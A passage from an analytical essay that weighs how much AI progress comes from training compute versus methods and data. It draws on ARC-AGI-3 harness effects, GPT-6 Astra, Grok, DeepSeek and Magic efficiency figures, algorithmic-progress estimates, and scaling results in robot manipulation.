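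OpenAI had found the same effect a few weeks earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also improved with a harness built by Nvidia, going from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level.

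OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because it trains its models to work with them and customers use them that way. That is a reasonable argument about what customers can expect from the product, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models because it holds the software fixed. On that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. The popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% uses a different harness for each model, so 37 points of the gap come from the software.

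The remaining 55 points are still a huge gain, and more training compute may have contributed a good deal. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but did not claim it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks.

### Astra against the longer trend

Models quickly approach the maximum score on single benchmarks, which can also exaggerate improvements. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together so that models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

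Epoch AI gives Astra a score of 167. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and at 14 points a year, that would rise to about 167 after 21 months. The same growth rate starting from o1-mini, three months earlier, gives 164. Astra is therefore on the trend or slightly above it, and OpenAI's largest run did not produce a visible break from the trend.

This is compatible with a large effect of compute, because the trend already includes years of growing clusters. But GPT-5 is on the same trend line, even though it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The pace more than doubled with reasoning, a change of method. If the size of the final training run were the main influence, the line should have flattened around GPT-5 and steepened with Astra.

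Another broad index shows a smaller gain. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch post lists the following scores on the version in use at the time:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62.1 |
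| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 58.7 |

By this measure, Astra was 0.3 points better than the model it replaced and behind three models from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test questions. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same score, although neither model had changed in those few days. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Scores also depend on which tests the index includes. For example, when Sol didn't get a question right on a knowledge test, it gave a wrong answer 92% of the time instead of declining to answer. Astra did so 51% of the time, but The Next Web notes that it did worse than Sol on scientific programming and on reasoning over long texts.

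### What changed besides the hardware

OpenAI says that Astra brings together "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so by its own account several things changed at once.

| Area | What OpenAI has confirmed | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model | Number of parameters and architecture |
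| Data | More than 10 trillion text tokens, synthetic data, work samples from professionals | The share of each source |
| Reinforcement learning | It was one of the "big bets" | Compute, tasks and method |
| Supervision of training | Other models played a significant role for the first time | What exactly they did |

The synthetic data make Astra's compute harder to estimate. OpenAI generated them with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised models, so some of the computation behind Astra went into training those earlier models and producing the examples. A count of chips and days at Abilene leaves out this computation, just as GraphCast's training total leaves out the physical simulation behind its weather records.

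But OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and it says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". If Astra now produces better contracts and spreadsheets, some of the credit belongs to the people who helped create those examples, and more chips would not have replaced them.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped". In a looped network, data pass through some of the same layers more than once, which adds computation to each token without adding parameters. OpenAI says that Astra solves problems with fewer written steps, and looping could help explain why. But OpenAI has not confirmed the looping, and Brockman would not discuss the architecture.

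Brockman told Stratechery that much of the additional compute went into safety and alignment, the effort to make a model do what its users intend, but he gave no figures. If the share was large, the arithmetic above overstates the compute that made Astra better at mathematics.

### Colossus, Grok 3 and Grok 4

In December 2024, the investor Gavin Baker predicted that xAI's next model, Grok 3, would surpass all its rivals if the scaling laws held. xAI was training it on Colossus, its new supercomputer in Memphis, which was larger than any its competitors were known to have used for one model.

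xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and said that it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Grok 3 went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its results in mathematics were less clear. xAI advertised a score of 93% on the 2025 AIME competition, for which it had taken the most common answer from 64 attempts. With a single attempt per problem, Grok 3's reasoning version scored below OpenAI's small o3-mini.

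Epoch AI's list of record-holders on the ECI goes from o1 in December 2024 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April, with no entry for Grok 3. This doesn't prove that Grok 3 fell short, because the index can include only models that testers have been able to run on enough benchmarks, but it makes it hard to argue that Grok 3 surpassed every other model. Colossus was the world's leading AI supercomputer by March 2025, yet the record still went to companies that trained their models elsewhere.

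This outcome doesn't refute the scaling laws, because Baker's conclusion never followed from them. A scaling law predicts how one developer's results improve as it adds compute to a given method, not how developers with different methods will rank. For Grok 3 to win on hardware alone, its rivals would also have had to not improve their methods, and they were adopting reasoning at the time.

Grok 4 came closer to fulfilling the prediction. xAI trained it on Colossus, which by then had 200,000 GPUs, and released it in July 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, it scored 15.9%, nearly twice the previous best among commercial models. It also led the version of the Intelligence Index used at the time with 73 points, three more than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It held that lead for about a month, until GPT-5 came out.

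The main change from Grok 3 was how xAI used Colossus. Judging by its launch chart, xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. That supports the view that hardware helps once a developer has a good method for using it. Colossus let xAI try reinforcement learning on a scale that few others could afford.

Astra outperformed Grok 4 by much more than its extra training compute would predict. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of Grok 4's period used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Astra's run lasted 90 days, it used about 1.6 times as much. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in OpenAI's tests, which makes its odds of solving a puzzle about a hundred times Grok 4's. In a regression on 809 language models by Mertens and his co-authors, 1.6 times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 1.17. If Astra's run lasted twice as long, the multiplier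 would be about 1.5. The regression used a different test, and Astra may have spent more inference compute on each puzzle, but an error of a factor of two or three in Astra's estimated training compute could not explain such a large difference in odds.

### Comparing developers by their machines

SpaceXAI shares its newer site, Colossus 2, with Cursor and with its competitor Anthropic, whose models led the table above. Outsiders don't know how the three companies divide the chips or how many SpaceXAI uses for training, so they can't work out from the site's size how much compute goes into a new Grok model. OpenAI's launch table doesn't include Grok, so it doesn't show how SpaceXAI's latest model compares with Astra.

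The better-documented models also come from different kinds of access to hardware:

| Model | Where it trained | What outsiders know about the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Colossus, Memphis | xAI's claims and Epoch AI's estimates |
| GPT-5.5 | Abilene | GB200 systems, number not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | Abilene | More than 100,000 GPUs, length of run not published |

Comparing developers can still rule out the idea that the company with the biggest machine automatically has the best model, because Grok 3 is a counterexample. Together, Astra and Grok 4 support the weak claim, since both came from some of the largest runs of their time and set records on difficult tests.

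Such a comparison can't measure how much of a lead is due to hardware. Mertens and his co-authors found roughly 40-fold differences in efficiency even among models from the same company and period. The compute used in the leading developers' training runs probably differs by much less, perhaps a factor of three, so the better model may easily come from the smaller run.

A better test would compare two models from the same company that differ only in the amount of compute. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol do not qualify because OpenAI changed the base model, the data and the training between them. Developers often train a series of smaller models before a large run to check that its recipe will scale. If OpenAI did this for Astra, it could show what the 100,000 GPUs added by publishing the smaller models' scores.

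## DeepSeek and Magic: strong models from less hardware

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes its models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run them. It also publishes many of the training details that OpenAI and SpaceXAI withhold. Its models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones while using much less compute. This seriously challenges the middle claim, that growth in compute is the main cause of progress.

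### The cost of training DeepSeek-V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took about 54 days and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same amount of computation in 23 hours.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
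|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek calculated the total from an assumed rental price, so the total doesn't show what the company paid for its machines or staff. DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and experiments. The technical report describes eight comparison models that DeepSeek trained to test two design choices. These took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 11% of the final run's compute. Adding tests of low-precision arithmetic probably brings the share to about a fifth, not counting any ideas that failed.

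DeepSeek's figure for the final training run is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 follows the scaling laws, although its formulas predict only how much compute a model takes to train, not how well it performs.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 64.4% to 52.8% on MMLU-Pro and by 61.6% to 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. But Llama was slightly better at predicting a general collection of text, so V3's lead in mathematics probably comes partly from its training data, in which DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code.

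### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 is a mixture of experts. In most layers, it replaces one large block of parameters with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One of them processes every token. A small router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and the layer uses only the eight with the highest scores:

block output = shared expert(u) + g₁ · expert₁(u) + … + g₈ · expert₈(u)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, and the weights g come from the router's scores and add up to 1. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the other chips have to wait. After each training step, DeepSeek therefore makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

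V3 uses about an eighteenth of its parameters per token, but its efficiency gain is less than 18-fold because a model that used all of them would perform better. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that mixtures of experts roughly double training efficiency, and that DeepSeek's version may triple it.

Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster. V3 does most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. If a whole table of numbers shares one scale, one very large value can force many small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek gives each small group of numbers its own scale, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

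The H800 also lost accuracy when adding up long lists of 8-bit products. In one test with 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise format after every 128 products. In trial runs on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit arithmetic.

The third saving is in memory. To generate a token, a language model uses information about every earlier token, known as keys and values, which it stores in a cache. At V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. V3 stores 576, including a compressed summary of 512 numbers that it can use to rebuild the keys and values. For a text of 128,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, this shrinks the cache from about 510 gigabytes to 9, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800. *Serving Large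 Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller saving, of up to 93.3%, but the percentage depends on which older design is the baseline.

Of these techniques, only the mixture of experts lowers the FLOP count for training. The others let the same hardware do more. A small cache matters most when a model serves many users or writes long chains of thought. A mixture of experts needs a good network, because the chips constantly exchange tokens. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.

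### R1 and the value of a good base model

DeepSeek built its first well-known reasoning model, R1, on V3's base model. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This took 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, or 5.3 million attempts. Even if the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and learning from them would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, half a percent of V3's pretraining compute. The share of GPU-hours would be higher, since chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Comparing attempts at the same question also saved compute by avoiding the second network that an older method trains to predict the reward, which is usually about as large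 as the model itself.

The cheap final stage of training depended on an expensive earlier stage. DeepSeek's researchers believe the base model already had the potential to reason, partly because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

R1 and V3 can also be set beside GPT-4.5, which took about 20 times V3's training compute on Epoch AI's low estimate:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.5 |
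|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 42.0% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 62.5% |

DeepSeek and OpenAI each tested their own models, so small differences in their scores mean little. The large gap on factual questions matches the one between GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

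### Learning from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. As in pretraining, the student can learn from every token of a solution. V3's chat version learned to reason partly from an internal version of R1, which explains why its post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek also used R1 to teach several smaller models, which then outperformed their original versions.

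Some distillation happened by accident. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately put synthetic text into V3's pretraining data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned indirectly from models that took far more compute to train, and DeepSeek's total does not include that compute. Nobody has measured how much this helped. V3's low cost is partly a result of other companies having built strong models first, so a company trying to build the first model at a new level could not count on the same savings.

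Distillation doesn't always require a stronger outside model. For its fourth generation, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined their skills in a single student. The student writes its own answers, and training adjusts its probabilities towards those the specialists would assign. For each token, the quantity to reduce is:

mismatch = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

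The sum covers the possible next tokens and equals zero when student and teacher agree. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns what to do after its own mistakes, which might never appear in a teacher's polished solutions.

### DeepSeek V4 and the gap to closed models

DeepSeek also trained larger models as its methods improved. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two, which DeepSeek first released as previews in April 2026. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula.

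| Model | Parameters per token | Total parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, even though its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than that of V3, the model V3.2 updates. The gain must come from better methods and twice as much training text. V4 also compresses its memory of earlier text much further. With a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 would need, and its cache is a tenth the size.

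Flash and Pro come close to the controlled comparison that is missing for GPT-6 Astra, because the same company trained them at about the same time on similar amounts of text. Pro took almost four times as much compute to train, and it is better at recalling facts and at the hardest tasks that require many steps. Flash reaches similar results on reasoning tests when it generates longer chains of thought, so more inference compute could replace the extra training compute on some tasks but not on others.

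DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models, whose parameters are private, by about three to six months in reasoning. The estimate comes from a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best closed models have improved since. A later update to Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. In OpenAI's launch table a few weeks later, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If the versions of the index are comparable, a sizeable gap remained.

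The gap in compute is much larger. V4-Pro's pretraining took about an eightieth of the 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for a 90-day run of Astra. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5. Prices include profit margins, but DeepSeek's smaller cache and low parameter count per token probably make V4-Pro much cheaper to run.

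### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

Magic, an American company that wants to automate programming and AI research, claims much larger savings. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) reports that Magic's new base model matches V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute for about $4 million.

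Magic measured loss in bits per byte, the number of bits a model would need on average to encode each byte of a text:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂(p) / number of bytes

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that occurred. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. Magic used private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems, and removed documents that overlapped with its training data. Lower scores are better:

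| Held-out text | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Magic, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Magic, ten times as much | Claimed saving over V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48-fold |
| Research papers | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45-fold |
| Worked mathematics | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127-fold |

These savings are sensitive to small errors in the scores. On private code, ten times the compute lowered Magic's score by 0.008. At that rate, an error of 0.002 in either company's score, about 1%, would change the claimed saving by a factor of 1.8. An error that size alone couldn't erase a fiftyfold saving, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

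A bigger problem is that Magic picked its training data to favour programming and AI research, while DeepSeek built a general model that also has to handle Chinese and many other subjects. The claimed saving over V4-Pro ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers. Better training methods alone should produce a saving that varies less between subjects, so some of the saving probably comes from concentrating on a narrower range of text.

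Magic made these measurements itself, and an outside company, Fireworks, checked only the rival models' scores. Magic also cites evidence that two newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, were 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, an older Chinese model. Magic claims to be 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2 on private code, about ten times the gain these much larger developers achieved. A gain that large is possible, but the claim needs strong evidence.

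Independent testers would need access to Magic's model, and to records of the training run to confirm how much compute it used. They would have to choose the test text themselves, preferably text written after both companies had finished training. They should also give both base models the same post-training and compare them on practical tasks, since a lower loss does not guarantee better mathematics, as with Llama and V3. To separate the effects of methods and data, they could train small models with each company's methods on one shared dataset.

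### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually ask how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Byrnes compares several that seem to agree:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI | 2.8-fold (compute halves every 8 months) | Training |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 4-fold | Training, including better use of hardware |
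| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold | Running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
| Byrnes | about 1.3-fold | Design of the network and core training method only |

Over seven years, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year compounds to more than 1,000 times, while a gain of 1.3 times a year compounds to about six times. Byrnes argues that the higher figures combine very different things. He attributes the falling cost of running models mainly to distillation, since each new large model can be used to train better small ones. If he is right, cheap small models depend partly on the large clusters used to train the models they were distilled from.

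He also suspects that some estimates count hardware twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the network can't keep up, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but adding that to an estimate that already assumes 60% utilisation for all the new chips would count the same gain twice. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation.

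One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these numbers so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he has no experience training language models. Still, the example shows how modest gains in several areas can combine into a large fall in cost, and how much of that fall may be due to data.

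### Gains that appear only at scale

Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that most saved little compute. Two important ones, the switch to the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text, save more compute in larger training runs.

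Suppose, for example, that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute as a multiple of today's and the two methods are equal at C = 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. Even if nobody improves the new method further, the compute saving grows to 2.5-fold at 100 times today's scale and tenfold at 100,000 times.

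In this example, a company would gain nothing from the new method without buying a larger machine, and it would get less from the larger machine if it kept the old method. The extra saving needs both, so it can't be credited to hardware or methods alone. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and his co-authors attributed to shared methods doesn't account for this, because their regression assumes the same saving at every scale. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar limitation in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and the economy, whose measure of effective compute reduces all progress in methods to a single number.

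Magic's experience supports the argument that finding better methods takes hardware too. Magic credits its efficiency to tens of changes, and it found that many ideas that improve tiny models do not help large ones. A company therefore has to test ideas at a reasonably large scale, as DeepSeek did with its comparison models. But DeepSeek has far fewer chips than OpenAI and still found methods that others wanted to copy, so good ideas can't come only from a large budget for experiments.

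### Small models and large clusters

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that smaller models increasingly beat larger ones, and that size and training compute are therefore poor guides to performance. DeepSeek's V3, for example, beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with a fraction of the compute per token. The updated V4-Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index when the larger V4-Pro scored 44. The update raised Flash's score by 10 points over the April preview, which had trailed Pro by 4.

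Such comparisons usually set a newer small model against an older large one, so they show that methods and data have improved, not that size has stopped mattering. The updated Flash had extra training that the Pro model in the comparison lacked. When DeepSeek released Flash and Pro together, Pro was better overall. Hooker's point is still a strong argument against judging a model by its training compute alone, because a large training run can lose its advantage within months.

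It is a weaker argument against building large clusters, since their owners can adopt efficient methods too. After Magic's claimed fiftyfold saving, ten times more compute still lowered its loss by 4% on private code and 9% on worked mathematics. Magic presents efficiency as the only route open to a company that does not yet have 100,000 chips, and it plans to keep scaling.

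## Robot manipulation

Robot manipulation is the use of mechanical arms and grippers to pick up, open, fold or assemble things. Developers of language models could start with text people had already written, but no comparable record exists of the movements and forces in everyday physical work, so robot developers have to produce most of their training data themselves.

They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while a computer records camera images and joint movements. A network then learns to predict the person's next movement from the images, a method called imitation learning. One robot can supply at most 24 hours of recordings a day, and more chips don't raise that limit. Practice by trial and error has the same limit, and a robot that makes mistakes can break dishes, grippers or itself. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play more games on more chips. Manipulation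 is therefore a severe test of the strong claim, that more hardware is enough with methods and data unchanged.

### Results from 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute, and that reported how often a robot succeeded at its task. Some of the robots were real and some simulated. They fitted each experiment with its own curve:

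failure rate = (A / X)^α + E

X is the resource that varied, α sets how fast failures fall as X grows, and E is the failure rate that remains however large X gets. Leaving E aside, the median exponents imply the following:

| What grew | Experiments | Median α | Fall in failures from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.217 | 39% | 24-fold |
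| Model size | 34 | 0.172 | 33% | 56-fold |
| Compute | 24 | 0.105 | 21% | 736-fold |

All 24 compute experiments came from a single paper, which varied how many times the model went through its training data. They therefore come close to directly testing the strong claim, and extra compute helped much less than extra data did. The experiments were small, with the largest run using only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 736-fold figure also depends heavily on using the median exponent. With the mean exponent of 0.141, halving the failures takes about 140 times the compute.

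The averages may also overstate how much more data and larger models help. Sartor and Thompson concentrated on curves with α between 0 and 1, which excluded any experiment where a larger model or more data made the robot worse. They conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compare a robot's failure rate with a language model's loss, which are different quantities.

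Reliability is the bigger problem, because the best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%, while factories and homes often need more than 99%. Cutting failures from 33% to 1% would take about ten million times as much data at the median exponent, and about 300,000 times as much at the mean exponent. Nobody will collect that much by steering robots in a laboratory. The robots also improved more slowly on unfamiliar tasks (mean data exponent 0.155) than on familiar ones (0.389).

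### More places or more demonstrations

Some kinds of data help far more than others. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry from place to place without a robot. They trained a separate model for each task and tested it in eight places it had never seen, with unfamiliar objects. Testers scored every step without knowing which model was controlling the arm. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum:

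| Training places, each with its own object | Pouring from a bottle | Placing a computer mouse on its pad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 8 | 63% | 56% |
| 32 | 88% | 92% |

The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In a separate test with 16 places, the pouring score fell from 78% to 73% and the mouse score from 66% to 63% when the number of demonstrations rose from 800 to 6,400. Training on the larger sets also took more steps, so neither the extra demonstrations nor the extra compute helped.

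Models trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four simple tasks. The bottle stayed capped during the pouring tests. Four people collected all the data for two of the tasks in an afternoon. The study's longest training run took 75 hours on eight chips. A 100,000-chip cluster could in principle do the same work in less than half a minute.

Enlarging the system's network for interpreting camera images raised the pouring score from 66% to 90%, but enlarging its network for producing movements did not help. The image network also needed earlier training on ordinary pictures, without which the score was 3%.

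In *π0.5* (2025), the American start-up Physical Intelligence ran a better-controlled test of variety, using wheeled robots that tidy homes. It trained versions of a model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct samples for the same number of steps, so neither the quantity of data nor the compute changed. Scores in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. To get this gain, a company has to send people and robots into more homes to collect data.

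### Generalist's half-million hours

Another start-up, Generalist, has tried to remove the shortage by collecting data on a large scale. It gives people wearable pincers that record what they see and do at work, so most of its recordings need no robot. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a dataset of 270,000 hours.

The company varied both model size and data. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. More pretraining data also lowered the error, following a power law. These results favor owners of large clusters, because a big dataset needs a big model to make full use of it.

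Most of these results measure how well the model predicts the next movement, which is an unreliable guide to what a robot can do. Lin and colleagues found that one way of adapting their image network gave a lower prediction error than another (0.0049 against 0.0060) but a worse score on the real arm (72% against 90%). Small errors can push a robot into positions absent from its training data, and the average prediction error over recorded movements does not capture this. But Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots, in which more pretraining data raised the success rate.

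Robotics still appears to be limited by data, judging by the company's own figures, although the company announced that it is "no longer limited by data". Its training system can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours, while its collectors were adding about 10,000 hours a week. At that speed, the system can process a week's new recordings in four hours. A training run may go through the data several times, but the system is still much faster at processing recordings than people are at collecting them.

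In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* presented a model that trained on more than 500,000 hours and then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. The company compared it with the earlier model on three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

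The first two columns show the combined effect of pretraining data and compute, which raised average success from 19% to 64%. The rise from 64% to 99% is much harder to explain because Generalist made several changes at once. It used more data and an undisclosed amount of extra compute, changed its pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and improved how the model runs. The dataset slightly less than doubled. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, that would have lowered the failure rate only from 36% to about 31%, but it fell to 1%. The exponent comes from much smaller experiments, but the gap is so wide that new methods probably account for much of the improvement.

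### Using compute to replace missing data

With more compute, robots can get more practice in simulation, where a thousand of them can work at once without damaging real equipment. But simulators only approximate friction, soft materials and the contact between a finger and an object, so a movement that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. This problem is called the sim-to-real gap.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The simulation varied the cube's size, the friction and other conditions so that the network could not depend on one version of the physics. The real hand then solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns of a face, but only 20% of the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Training with this much compute produced a skill that nobody could have taught by demonstration,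 but the hand was still unreliable, and longer solves gave it more chances to drop the cube.

Simulators can now also provide demonstrations for robots to copy. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can watch one demonstration lasting a few seconds and attempt the task straight away. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. The model can also follow a simulated demonstration, even though its pretraining contained no simulated data. Generalist gives no success rate for simulated demonstrations, so those trials show only that the transfer is possible.

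A learned world model replaces the hand-written physics of a simulator with a network that predicts what will happen next. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence uses one to generate a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. The robot model receives the picture along with its instructions and outputs movements to produce that scene. The pictures improved its performance on oddly worded requests, such as one for "an object I would use to eat soup", but they cannot show how hard to grip the object.

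Video of people working is far more plentiful than recordings of robots, but human hands differ from robot grippers. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robots gained most from video of people when their earlier training had covered many tasks, places and types of robot. Developers therefore need a lot of robot data before the cheaper human video becomes useful.

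Physical Intelligence also trains on its robots' failures. It labels each recording by speed, quality and whether it contains a mistake, then prompts the trained model for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. Leaving out the recordings of robots acting on their own made *π0.7* worse on all the tasks in that comparison. Training on these recordings resembles the way a game program learns from its own play, but each attempt still takes time on a physical robot.

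Sergey Levine, a founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that once a robot can recombine its skills, its capabilities rise "more than linearly with the amount of data". This can be consistent with the diminishing returns in the power laws, because the number of tasks a robot can attempt may grow quickly while its success rate on each one improves slowly. For example, a robot that can combine 20 actions with 50 objects has 1,000 possible tasks.

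### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the industry has scaled the wrong kind of model. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text holds only a small part of what people and animals learn by watching and acting, and that a machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan. He has founded a company to build such models, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

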